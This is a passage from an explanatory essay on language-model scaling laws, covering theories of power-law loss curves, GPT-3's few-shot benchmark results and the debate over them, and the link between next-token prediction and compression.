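The order ran from books, papers and general web text to mathematics and factual material, and then to reasoning, question answering and code. Common tokens came before rare ones, and tokens that the model could predict from a few preceding words came before those that needed hundreds.

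The agreement is partly arithmetic, because the average loss combines the individual losses. If the drops are short, the rate at which the average falls has to follow the number of tokens dropping at each moment. The empirical finding is that the drops are short and alike. The power law in the learning times still needs an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with their complexity while the frequency of each one shrinks exponentially, which together produce a power law. If each level of complexity has 10 times as many patterns as the one below and each pattern is 20 times rarer, the number of patterns with frequency f scales as f^(−0.77). They did not measure these rates in real text.

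Their control experiment is better evidence that the mixture of difficulties matters. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, with equal numbers of each. It learned the short ones first and the long ones last, but the average loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law. In another experiment, they trained a 290-million-parameter model with more weight on text whose tokens were due to be learned in the coming phase of training. The validation loss fell 11% faster, though this method needs an earlier run to measure when tokens are learned.

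### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues, who used a series of trained models to estimate the entropy of text, went on to predict an exponent without fitting it to the loss curve. Their argument concerns how far back a model can usefully look. Tokens close together are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens as n^(−β), where n is the distance between them. A dataset of P tokens has random noise of about P^(−1/2), which hides any weaker correlation. The longest useful distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty about the next token, above its floor, falls as n^(−γ) with n tokens of context, then

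L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short children's stories that OpenAI's models wrote, β is about 0.88 and γ about 0.325. Doubling the useful distance therefore takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the loss above the floor by 20%, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions matched the measured learning curves within the margin of error, at nearly all points tested on TinyStories and all points on WikiText.

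This is an impressive match for a theory with no adjustable constants, but it covers a narrow range. The largest datasets let the models use only a few tens of tokens of context, and the theory assumes that a model quickly learns everything within that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues also used the whole loss when they rescaled their curves to compare them, without subtracting a floor, which tends to make an exponent look too small. This may partly explain why Barkeshli and colleagues found much larger data exponents for web text, about 0.4 to 0.5.

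### Power laws from data that has none

Most of these accounts trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data has to contain one. They generated random walks on a network of 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 links. Each step of a walk goes to a randomly chosen neighbour, so a transformer predicting the next point only has to learn which points are linked. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one, and power laws fitted it far better than exponential curves.

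They then made the data more like language in stages. The simplest version chose each token from the previous one alone, using pair frequencies from web text. The next two came from small transformers that the researchers had trained on that text. The results for two-layer transformers were:

| Training data | Estimated floor (nats per token) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
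| Random walks on a random graph | not given | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs from web text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents are smaller for richer data, so they depend at least partly on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady decline, although the model-size exponent is flat between the last two rows. The exponents also depend on the learner. On the random walks, simple counting would eventually have a data exponent of 1, but the transformers reached only 0.75. On web text, the average model-size exponent rose from 0.35 to about 0.50 when the researchers changed how the initial weights and learning rates scale with network width, though they also changed the passage length and batch size.

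Loss may fall as a power law partly because of training. With a fixed amount of text and one pass through it, a larger model reaches a given loss in fewer steps, so size may make good solutions easier to find. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives another explanation, based on how networks store information. A network has to represent many more features than its vectors have entries, so the features overlap and interfere. This interference adds a term to the loss that falls as 1/m, where m is the vector length. If depth grows in proportion to m, the number of parameters N grows as m³ and this term falls as N^(−1/3), close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent. The match may be a coincidence, since interference accounts for only part of the loss.

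### Extending the line

Researchers can extend a scaling law on theoretical grounds only if they know that its cause continues beyond the largest model trained. For the discrete-pieces model, they would need to know how often predictions depend on pieces that no network has learned yet, and nobody has a way to measure this. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) analyzes a model whose performance follows a power law and then plateaus, because the power law in the data has only a finite extent.

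Cagnetta and colleagues' theory comes closest to predicting a change in the loss exponent in advance, because researchers can measure correlations in a text at distances that models don't yet exploit. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. According to the theory's formula, the loss exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts. It is unknown whether the theory still applies to models that read 100,000 tokens at a time.

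The fits are also less stable than their smooth curves make them look. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the constants changed with the range of runs included, even with the Chinchilla data. They add that ideal tuning at every size might remove the power law in model size altogether, since small models often fail because training doesn't find a good solution that they are large enough to hold. The floor on loss is especially uncertain. It is 0.306 nats per token in SoftQ, the best-fitting formula in Xu and colleagues' tests, compared with 1.82 in the refitted Chinchilla law. The two fits used different text, but 0.306 nats is only about a tenth of a bit per character, which is implausibly low for English.

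None of these accounts justifies extending the curves by many orders of magnitude. Shorter extensions have a better record, such as the run with eight times the compute that Chen and colleagues used to check their law, but their support comes from past success, not theory. Even with a reliable law for the loss, researchers could not tell from it what a larger model will learn. In the discrete-pieces model, learning a rare surname lowers the loss as much as learning a method for long division if both are needed for predictions equally often.

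## GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

Researchers had to train and test a larger model to find out what it could do, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on dozens of language tasks without adjusting its parameters for any of them. Some readers took the results as strong evidence for the scaling hypothesis, while others saw a bigger GPT-2 with middling scores.

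### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

OpenAI trained eight transformers with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's, except that attention in alternate layers covered mainly nearby tokens, which saves computation. The models could process 2,048 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-2. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, which was far too few for the largest by the later Chinchilla standard.

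About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl. OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled higher-quality text, which cut the collection from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from the extended WebText collection (22%), two collections of online books (8% each) and English Wikipedia (3%). OpenAI sampled some of the better sources disproportionately often for their size, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

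A zero-shot prompt describes the task in words and gives no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so anything the model picks up from the examples is gone once the prompt is. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. For LAMBADA, the test of supplying the last word of a passage, a few-shot prompt begins with solved examples like this one:

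`Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob`

It ends with an unsolved one:

`George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____. →`

These examples show the model that the answer must be exactly one word. Without them, it also assigns probability to other sensible continuations of the passage.

For multiple-choice tests, OpenAI calculated the probability the model gave each option, usually adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. For arithmetic, the model had to produce exactly the right number. Where OpenAI had separate development questions, it used them to choose how many examples to put in the prompt for the final test. The few-shot scores therefore involved a little tuning, but no further training.

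### Scores and model size

GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2 even without examples in the prompt. It scored 81.5 at answering questions about a document, compared with 55 for GPT-2 and 89 for people. It answered 14.6% of a set of factual questions correctly, up from GPT-2's 4.1%, and scored 21.2 BLEU on French-to-English translation, up from 11.5. Size doesn't explain all of the translation gain, because OpenAI had tried to keep foreign languages out of GPT-2's training text, while about 7% of the words in GPT-3's were in other languages.

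Adding examples raised most scores further:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (% correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 (best earlier model) |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 (fine-tuned system that looks up documents) |
| Natural Questions, factual questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 (fine-tuned model that can't look things up) |
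| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 34.9 (best system trained without paired translations) |
| SAT analogies (% correct) | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57 (average college applicant) |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none |

GPT-3 translated into English better than out of it. From English to Romanian it scored 21.0 BLEU, while the best system trained on paired translations scored 38.5. OpenAI suspected that the cause was GPT-3's token vocabulary, which was reused from GPT-2 and built from almost entirely English text.

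Scores on TriviaQA and translation rose smoothly with model size, but arithmetic improved abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter model, the second largest, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and fewer than 10% of the problems on every other arithmetic test. The 175-billion-parameter model solved all the two-digit additions, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit sums and a tenth of the five-digit ones. It often failed to carry a one, which suggests that its mistakes came from calculating incorrectly more than from recalling wrong answers.

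SuperGLUE is a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model that researchers had fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3's scores varied widely by task. It scored 92.0% on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the prompt several times did not help.

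GPT-3 had similar trouble with other tasks that compare two pieces of text. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its questions were written to fool language models. The seven smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance. On the third round of questions, the largest model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word.

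### Test questions in the training text

Training text taken from a large part of the web may include the test questions, or even the answers. OpenAI searched the training text for passages that overlapped with its tests and tried to remove them, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues estimated how much the remaining passages affected the test results.

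The GPT-3 researchers made a clean version of each test by removing every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. If the model had memorised answers, it should have done worse on the clean version. This removed more than half the questions from a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed. Three reading-comprehension tests lost over 90% of their questions. In the samples the researchers checked, the training text contained the passages but not the questions and answers.

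In PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, 29% of the questions were flagged as possibly overlapping with the training text, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller dropped by a similar amount. Since a small model can memorise much less, the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier, but they marked the result as doubtful. They also marked the result for the Winograd test of what pronouns refer to, because 132 of its 273 problems were in the training text in some form. LAMBADA also overlapped with the training text, but GPT-3's score on the clean questions was within 0.5% of its score on the full test. The researchers dropped the Wikipedia prediction tests used for GPT-2 because the training text contained almost all of them.

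"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a search of GPT-3's training data for the three-digit arithmetic test problems, written in two common forms. Only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions appeared there, far too few to explain the model's scores.

These checks make large-scale memorisation of the tests unlikely, but they would miss reworded questions. The researchers also acknowledged that the clean questions might happen to be easier, which could hide some memorisation.

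### Why the results counted as support

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, but it could to some degree translate, do arithmetic and answer questions, all with one set of parameters. This fits the third premise of the scaling argument, that better prediction should bring usable abilities.

Examples in the prompt also helped larger models more. Averaged over 42 tests, accuracy without examples rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with examples rose faster. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10. The larger models therefore had more knowledge and also made better use of the prompt. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are perhaps better at learning how to learn.

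Before GPT-3, some researchers had concluded that adding more hardware and data was "not the path forward", because two recent models differed about twofold in size but by only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. At 1.5 points per doubling, the step from 17 billion to 175 billion parameters should have added about 5 points. GPT-3 gained 8 points without examples in the prompt and 18 with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on an early review of the paper, pointed out that the results also confirmed OpenAI's forecast from the time of GPT-2.

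In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern linked the new abilities to a halving of the loss, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3. But the 3.3 is in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula fitted in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter, and perplexity fell from about 10 to 5.6. The correction does not weaken his argument, since it means the same new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction.

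### "GPT-3: a disappointing paper"

An early review, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" (nostalgebraist, 2020), argued that GPT-3 was only a larger GPT-2. Its pseudonymous author worked in machine learning and had used GPT-2 heavily, including for a bot that wrote Tumblr posts. He thought GPT-2 had been important because it showed what happens when a transformer gets much bigger, at a time when few people knew. Several groups had since built larger models, so he did not consider another increase in size a fundamental advance.

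He also thought the tests failed to measure what mattered. GPT-2 had impressed him with its general command of language, and he hardly took its modest scores on standard tests seriously. GPT-3 still scored well below the best fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE. For practical work, he expected a few days of building a labelled dataset to beat any prompt, and a fine-tuned model would also be much cheaper to run.

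nostalgebraist's main objection was to the claim that GPT-3 learned from examples. If it learned a task as it read the prompt, he argued, more examples should keep helping. The GPT-3 paper had many plots of scores against model size but only two against the number of examples. In the SuperGLUE plot, he thought the score rose from zero examples to one and then stayed nearly flat. Brown and colleagues saw a steady improvement in the same plot. They estimated that going from one example per task to eight helped GPT-3 about as much as roughly 500,000 extra training examples helped BERT. The other plot, for removing symbols from words, rose much more steeply for the largest model. nostalgebraist had missed it on his first reading and conceded that it was more impressive, but he did not change his mind.

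He found the arithmetic tests especially confusing because the prompts contained 50 solved problems. A model that has learned ordinary addition from its training text shouldn't need 50 examples to recognise it. "What information is conveyed by example #50 that wasn't already known by example #49?" he asked. The examples would matter more if GPT-3 could work out any formal system, including one in which the plus sign meant something strange. That would be a remarkable discovery, and he doubted OpenAI believed it had made one.

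The experiment he found most interesting got little attention. The researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked for a sentence using each one. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes". All five of its sentences were plausible. Children do similar tasks in studies of language learning, and earlier language models had struggled with them. But five sentences are too few to give a meaningful score, and the researchers did not compare model sizes.

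In the comments, nostalgebraist discussed the plots for individual tasks in the paper's appendix. He judged that few-shot scores on many tasks, including WiC, ANLI and most of the reading-comprehension tests, had nearly stopped improving by 175 billion parameters and were unlikely to reach the level of fine-tuned systems. Other plots were too noisy to read. He was more encouraged by the results on translation and a few common-sense tests. He argued that the loss improved smoothly with scale but individual task scores did not, and that averaging across tasks hid this.

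The commenter dxu saw sudden improvement after long flat stretches in the same plots, for example in arithmetic, ANLI and symbol removal. If abilities can arrive that way, a flat curve doesn't rule out a later jump. nostalgebraist attributed most of these jumps to noise, which is reasonable for the small, erratic tests but not for arithmetic. Each arithmetic score comes from 2,000 problems, and the rise in three-digit addition from under 10% to 80% is far too large to be chance. Neither of them could tell from a flat curve whether a jump was coming, so dxu's argument is hard to refute but also hard to use for prediction.

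He later reviewed his post and withdrew some of it. He regretted arguing about the model's name. He also regretted calling the paper one of the least interesting on transformers, because it was worth knowing what happened at that scale even if the answer was nothing new. He had assumed OpenAI meant few-shot prompting as a demonstration, not a way to use the model, so he was surprised when it released a service that let developers send prompts to GPT-3. He kept his main criticisms and still thought calling few-shot results "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion.

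### Limitations that OpenAI acknowledged

Brown and colleagues were more cautious about GPT-3 than many of their readers. They reported that its longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted earlier passages. The model seemed to have particular trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They suggested that it might be weak at comparing sentences because it processes text only from left to right, while BERT and similar models also use the words that come later. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

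"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" calls the training objective a "more fundamental limitation". Next-token prediction gives every token equal weight, whether it carries a key fact or is filler. Users have to turn any task into text prediction, although a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal. The model also has no experience of video or the physical world. The paper concludes that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and will probably need to be supplemented with another approach. It suggests learning the objective from human judgements, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding images.

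Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, whom Gwern named as leading believers in scaling, co-wrote the paper. Their caution contradicts the pretraining thesis but not the strong scaling hypothesis, which doesn't depend on text alone. It was a forecast, however, because GPT-3's loss was still falling roughly as the power law predicted, so its results could not show where the limits were.

### Prompts and tokens as obstacles

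Gwern responds to this kind of criticism in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, though he does not mention nostalgebraist's post. He argues that the tests underestimated GPT-3 because bad prompts and tokenisation "sabotaged" its scores.

The tokenisation problem arises because the model receives pieces of words, not letters or digits. The vocabulary can split numbers of the same length in different ways, so the ones digits of two numbers can end up in different positions within their tokens. The model then has to learn which digits each token contains before it can line them up and add them. Gwern reported that writing numbers with commas, which breaks them into more regular pieces, noticeably improved GPT-3's five-digit addition. Adding commas does not teach the model arithmetic, so at least some of the failures must have come from the format. He also blamed tokenisation for much of the poor performance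 on unscrambling words. Brown and colleagues had already pointed out that letter puzzles require the model to break its tokens into letters.

The best example of the prompt's effect is WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A comment on nostalgebraist's post reported that a user, Matt Brockman, had closed half of GPT-3's gap on this test by rewriting the prompt, without fine-tuning. If so, OpenAI's published chance-level score did not show that the model was unable to compare word meanings. But anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the best is using the test answers to choose it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

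Gwern draws a rule from this: generating text from a model can show that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. The rule is sound because a better prompt may always exist. But it also makes a claim of missing ability almost impossible to prove, since a defender can blame the prompt for any failure. A fairer standard would be how much effort it takes to find a working prompt and whether that prompt then works on new questions.

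Gwern and nostalgebraist agreed that standard tests were a poor measure of these models. Gwern thought that no one would expect GPT-3's jokes, parodies and programming tutorials from scores on LAMBADA or similar tests, and he wanted new tests of flexible writing. But while Gwern saw a qualitative leap from GPT-2, nostalgebraist was waiting for evidence that GPT-3 was different. He had worked with all four sizes of GPT-2 and found the same character and the same persistent gaps in each.

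### Learning a task or locating one

A model that performs better after reading examples may have learned the task from them, or the examples may only have indicated which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues left the question open. They described a range of possibilities, from recognising a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from scratch, and thought that where GPT-3 fell in this range might vary by task. They said that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach French.

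Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples often do no more than locate a task. If so, a good description without examples should work as well. They tested this on French-to-English translation, using OpenAI's public service and two models that they took to be the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. One of their prompts simply labelled the two languages, with a colon after each. Another introduced the answer as the work of a masterful French translator. These are the BLEU scores:

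| Prompt | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful" translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published result, 64 examples | 36.4 | 38.3 |

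On the larger model, each new prompt did better with no examples than OpenAI's format did with ten. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt made almost no difference, and adding one made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story, and the example's meaning had carried over into the next translation.

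The results fit their explanation but come from one task that nobody expected a model to learn from a prompt. On the smaller model, the colon prompt did slightly worse than ten examples in OpenAI's format. None of their prompts matched the score OpenAI published for 64 examples, and they could not reproduce that score because the service limited prompt length. Their versions of OpenAI's tests also mostly scored below the published figures, so the models or settings may have differed.

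The letter puzzles are better evidence of learning. Without examples, GPT-3 could hardly remove symbols inserted into a word, but it scored 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Its scores on other puzzles also rose. In one, the letters of "inevitably" appear as "lyinevitab", and GPT-3's score went from 4% with no examples to 38% with 100. OpenAI chose such puzzles because they are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, though it could not be certain that they didn't. GPT-3 must already have known the words, so at most it learned the rule for recovering them from the prompt. A clearer description of the task might also have raised the scores it got without examples.

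If the examples in a prompt only help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned, that would still support the idea that better prediction brings abilities, because the skill must have come from pretraining on text. But a model that only locates tasks can do nothing that its training text has not already taught it, so this would not support Gwern's stronger suggestion that varied text had forced the network to develop a general method for working out new tasks.

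nostalgebraist proposed a way to separate the two explanations, which was to replace ordinary addition with invented rules. If GPT-3 could really work out a system from examples, it should do almost as well on an invented arithmetic as on the real one, and its scores should depend on how complicated the rules were and not on how closely they resembled normal addition. OpenAI's ten arithmetic tests all used the standard meanings of the symbols, so they could not settle the matter. Dxu pointed out that many people would also fail to infer a new operation from a few examples, which is why such puzzles appear on intelligence tests. A poor score would therefore not show that the model had no general reasoning ability at all.

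## Why better prediction was said to require understanding

GPT-3's ability to do a task came from being trained only to predict the next token, whether a prompt teaches the model that task or only locates one it already learned. In 2020 it was far from obvious why such training should produce more than fluent imitation. The standard answer came from information theory. Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem, and once a compressor has used the obvious regularities in a text, it can shrink the text further only by using deeper ones, including facts about the world the text describes.

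### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compression program. Suppose a model reads "The water was" and gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "blue", 0.25 for "clear" and 0.25 for "green". The encoder divides the numbers from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so "blue" gets 0 to 0.5, "clear" gets 0.5 to 0.75 and "green" gets the rest. If the actual word is "clear", the encoder keeps the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75 and divides it again, using the model's probabilities for the word after that. If that word is "and", with a probability of 0.5 and the lower half of the stretch, the encoder is left with 0.5 to 0.625. This stretch contains exactly the binary fractions that start with 0.100, so the encoder can store the two words as the digits 100. The decoder runs the same model, finds that the number lies in the stretch for "clear", feeds that word back into the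 model and recovers "and" in the same way.

The width of the final stretch is the product of the probabilities, 0.25 × 0.5, and picking out a stretch of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits. Here that is 3 digits, 2 for "clear" and 1 for "and", which are the model's losses on those words in bits. A long text therefore takes almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on it. Conversely, a compressor that encodes a continuation in ℓ bits implicitly gives it a probability of about 2^(−ℓ). *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied this old result to modern networks and found that large language models work as general-purpose compressors.

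The decoder also needs the model, so the model's size counts toward the compressed total. By the 2020 parameter law, a model of GPT-2's size could encode WebText2, OpenAI's 96-gigabyte text collection, in about 9.5 gigabytes. Its 1.5 billion parameters take another 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, which brings the total to about an eighth of the original size. GPT-3 would shrink the encoded text to about 7 gigabytes, but Gwern puts the storage for GPT-3 itself at 500 to 800 gigabytes, so it would save space only on a much larger text collection.

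The sender can avoid this by not sending a trained model. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a first batch of text, both sides train on it, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network. By the end, the receiver has the trained model too. The total length of the code is the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the training curve. Jack Rae, first author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, has proposed this area as a practical measure of compression, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). A network scores better on it by learning quickly as well as by predicting well at the end.

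### Shannon, Solomonoff and the Hutter Prize

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. They kept guessing until they were right, and he recorded the number of guesses. The list of numbers carries the same information as the passage, because someone who would make the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the passage from it. Shannon used the frequency of each number to estimate that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Text made by picking at random among 26 letters and a space would have an entropy of 4.75 bits per character.

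In a 2011 paper that Gwern quotes, Collobert and colleagues pointed out that Shannon's guessers could draw on everything they knew about the language and the world. By then, programs that predicted from counts of short strings had reached 1.46 bits per character. Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn grammar, and even the nature of the world, from the 0.2 bits that separated such programs from people. That figure is based on the upper end of Shannon's range, and the gap is nearly 0.9 bits if the lower end is used.

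Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the early 1960s. It considers every computer program that would print the text so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and combines their predictions of what comes next according to those weights. Short programs dominate the result, and a program can be short only if it uses some real regularity in the text. No computer can carry out the procedure, because there is no general way to tell which programs will eventually print the text and which will run forever.

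The related minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes the size of the model plus the size of the data encoded with it. In Gwern's example of addition, a table of all two-digit sums takes about 8 kilobytes and a table of all five-digit sums about 18 gigabytes, but a procedure for adding takes the same space in both cases. Once the data include enough different sums, the shortest description must contain the procedure.

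His claim that a network will eventually switch to the procedure applies this argument to training, where it holds less strictly. Ordinary training minimises only the loss and does not penalise long solutions, so the preference for short ones has to come from the network's limited capacity or some built-in bias towards simplicity. GPT-3 was good at three-digit sums and poor at five-digit ones, which is consistent with a partly completed switch.

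The link between compression and intelligence came later. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Matt Mahoney, who proposed text compression as a test for AI in 1999, to the Hutter Prize of 2006. Marcus Hutter, who later devised the table-keeping model of learning curves, offered money for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so contestants gain nothing by storing the text in it, and a model as large as GPT-3 could never win. Hutter also worked on definitions of intelligence with Shane Legg, so the idea had a supporter among the founders of DeepMind, the laboratory Gwern associated with the weak scaling hypothesis. This may be why Gwern was unsure of Legg's view.

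### From letter frequencies to reasoning

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a training run as a progression through levels of language. Gwern gives rough figures, which he calls illustrative, from his experience watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What its text looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | nothing | random bytes |
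| about 5 | how often each letter and space occurs | alphanumeric gibberish |
| 3 to 4 | which words exist, punctuation, plurals | correct spelling without sense |
| under 3 | which words keep company, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | loosely related words |
| about 2 | how words like "after" connect others | sentences that mean something, often false |
| 1 to 2 | consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | passes for human for a few sentences |

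Programs that rely on counts of short strings begin to fall behind at around 2 bits. They can memorise more of the training text, but they cannot reliably close a bracket or quotation mark that opened much earlier.

Further progress brings tiny numerical gains. In Gwern's example, Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, and any reader would notice if "he" appeared instead. A model that picks between the two pronouns at random loses one bit, so perfect knowledge of the pronoun would save only 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later is a much worse error, but Gwern estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, or less than one bit in about 1,700 words.

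He concludes that "the last bits are deepest". He argues that after the easy gains, the remaining improvements in prediction require causal reasoning, common sense or insight into other people's plans. A model that expects ice cream to melt in a freezer will have a higher prediction error, measured in bits. He compares this to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mainly in rare choices, one of which can put a person in prison. A small improvement in the average quality of decisions could matter enormously if it comes from making those rare choices better.

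The arithmetic supports half of this. Failures of understanding add very few bits to the loss, so a model can have a low loss and still make them. But memorising shallow facts lowers the loss too. An arbitrary eight-digit telephone number takes 27 bits to encode, so a model that has memorised one reduces its total loss as much when the number reappears as it would by getting right 27 pronouns it would otherwise have guessed at 50-50. Gwern's best reply is that memorising the number helps only if it comes up again, whereas the rule for pronouns helps in every new text that has a Janelle in it. That is a good reason to expect general rules to lower the loss more in the long run, but how long that takes depends on the mixture of general rules and arbitrary facts in the text, which nobody has measured.

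Wang and colleagues found that a model learns ordinary prose before reasoning and code, which gives some support to the order Gwern proposed. Gwern also reports that the last small reductions in loss seemed to make a disproportionate difference to the quality of the text he sampled, but this is one user's impression.

### How much room was left between GPT-3 and people

Gwern says people achieve about 0.7 bits per character and asks what makes up the "missing" 0.4 bits or more between them and his models. Checking whether that gap existed requires converting GPT-3's loss to bits per character.

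Gwern saw the loss halve between GPT-2 and GPT-3 because he mixed units. His 3.32 for GPT-2 is in bits per token, while his 1.73 for GPT-3 is almost certainly in nats. Brown and colleagues do not name a unit in the caption to their loss curve, but they present it as a continuation of the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in nats. The 2020 compute law gives 1.76 nats for GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days, very close to 1.73. If the 1.73 were in bits, GPT-3's loss would be 1.20 nats, about a third below the trend, but Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it. In a footnote, Gwern calls the same 1.73 a perplexity, which is a different quantity.

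At 4.3 characters per token, the figures convert as follows:

| | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| People, Gwern's figure | 2.09 | 3.01 | 0.70 |
| People, Shannon's range | 1.79 to 3.87 | 2.58 to 5.59 | 0.6 to 1.3 |

On these numbers, GPT-2 predicted text almost as well as people, and GPT-3 predicted it better, slightly surpassing even the lower end of Shannon's range. The 0.4-bit gap between models and people had therefore already closed.

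In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 19 general-purpose models predicted web pages collected in the autumn of 2023. The models scored between 0.527 and 0.649 bits per character. Even the worst, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-7B at 0.649, beat Gwern's figure for people, yet it solved only 3.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 9.8% of a set of Python exercises.

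Either human-level prediction does not bring human understanding, or 0.7 is the wrong human level for this text. The second is at least partly true. Shannon's guessers saw up to 100 characters of printed English without capitals or punctuation. GPT-3 can use nearly 9,000 characters, and Scheibner's finding that uncertainty keeps falling over contexts that long suggests the extra text helps. Web pages also contain menus, legal notices and copied passages, which a model can partly reproduce from memory. And people cannot state probabilities for thousands of possible words, so Shannon had to work out bounds from their guesses. The bounds are so wide that GPT-3's loss could be anywhere from about the same as a person's to less than half of it.

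Gwern knew that the human comparisons were poor. He found no human figures for WebText or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed news text. On LAMBADA, GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them, while OpenAI gave a human range of 1 to 2 without a source. On another test, which used shuffled sentences, GPT-2's perplexity was 43 and the extrapolated human figure was 12. He guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, and used that guess to forecast the compute needed to close the gap. But perplexities of 43 and 12 correspond to losses of 3.76 and 2.48 nats, which differ only by a factor of about 1.5.

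His definition of success, however, required more than predicting well on average. He imagined a model that predicts every string as well as a person does, including dialogues, exam questions and tutoring sessions, and asked how anyone could then deny that it understood. Falcon-7B falls far short of this. A model can beat people on average because it has memorized more names, dates and boilerplate, and still predict much worse than they do on passages that require reasoning.

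### An argument that proves too much

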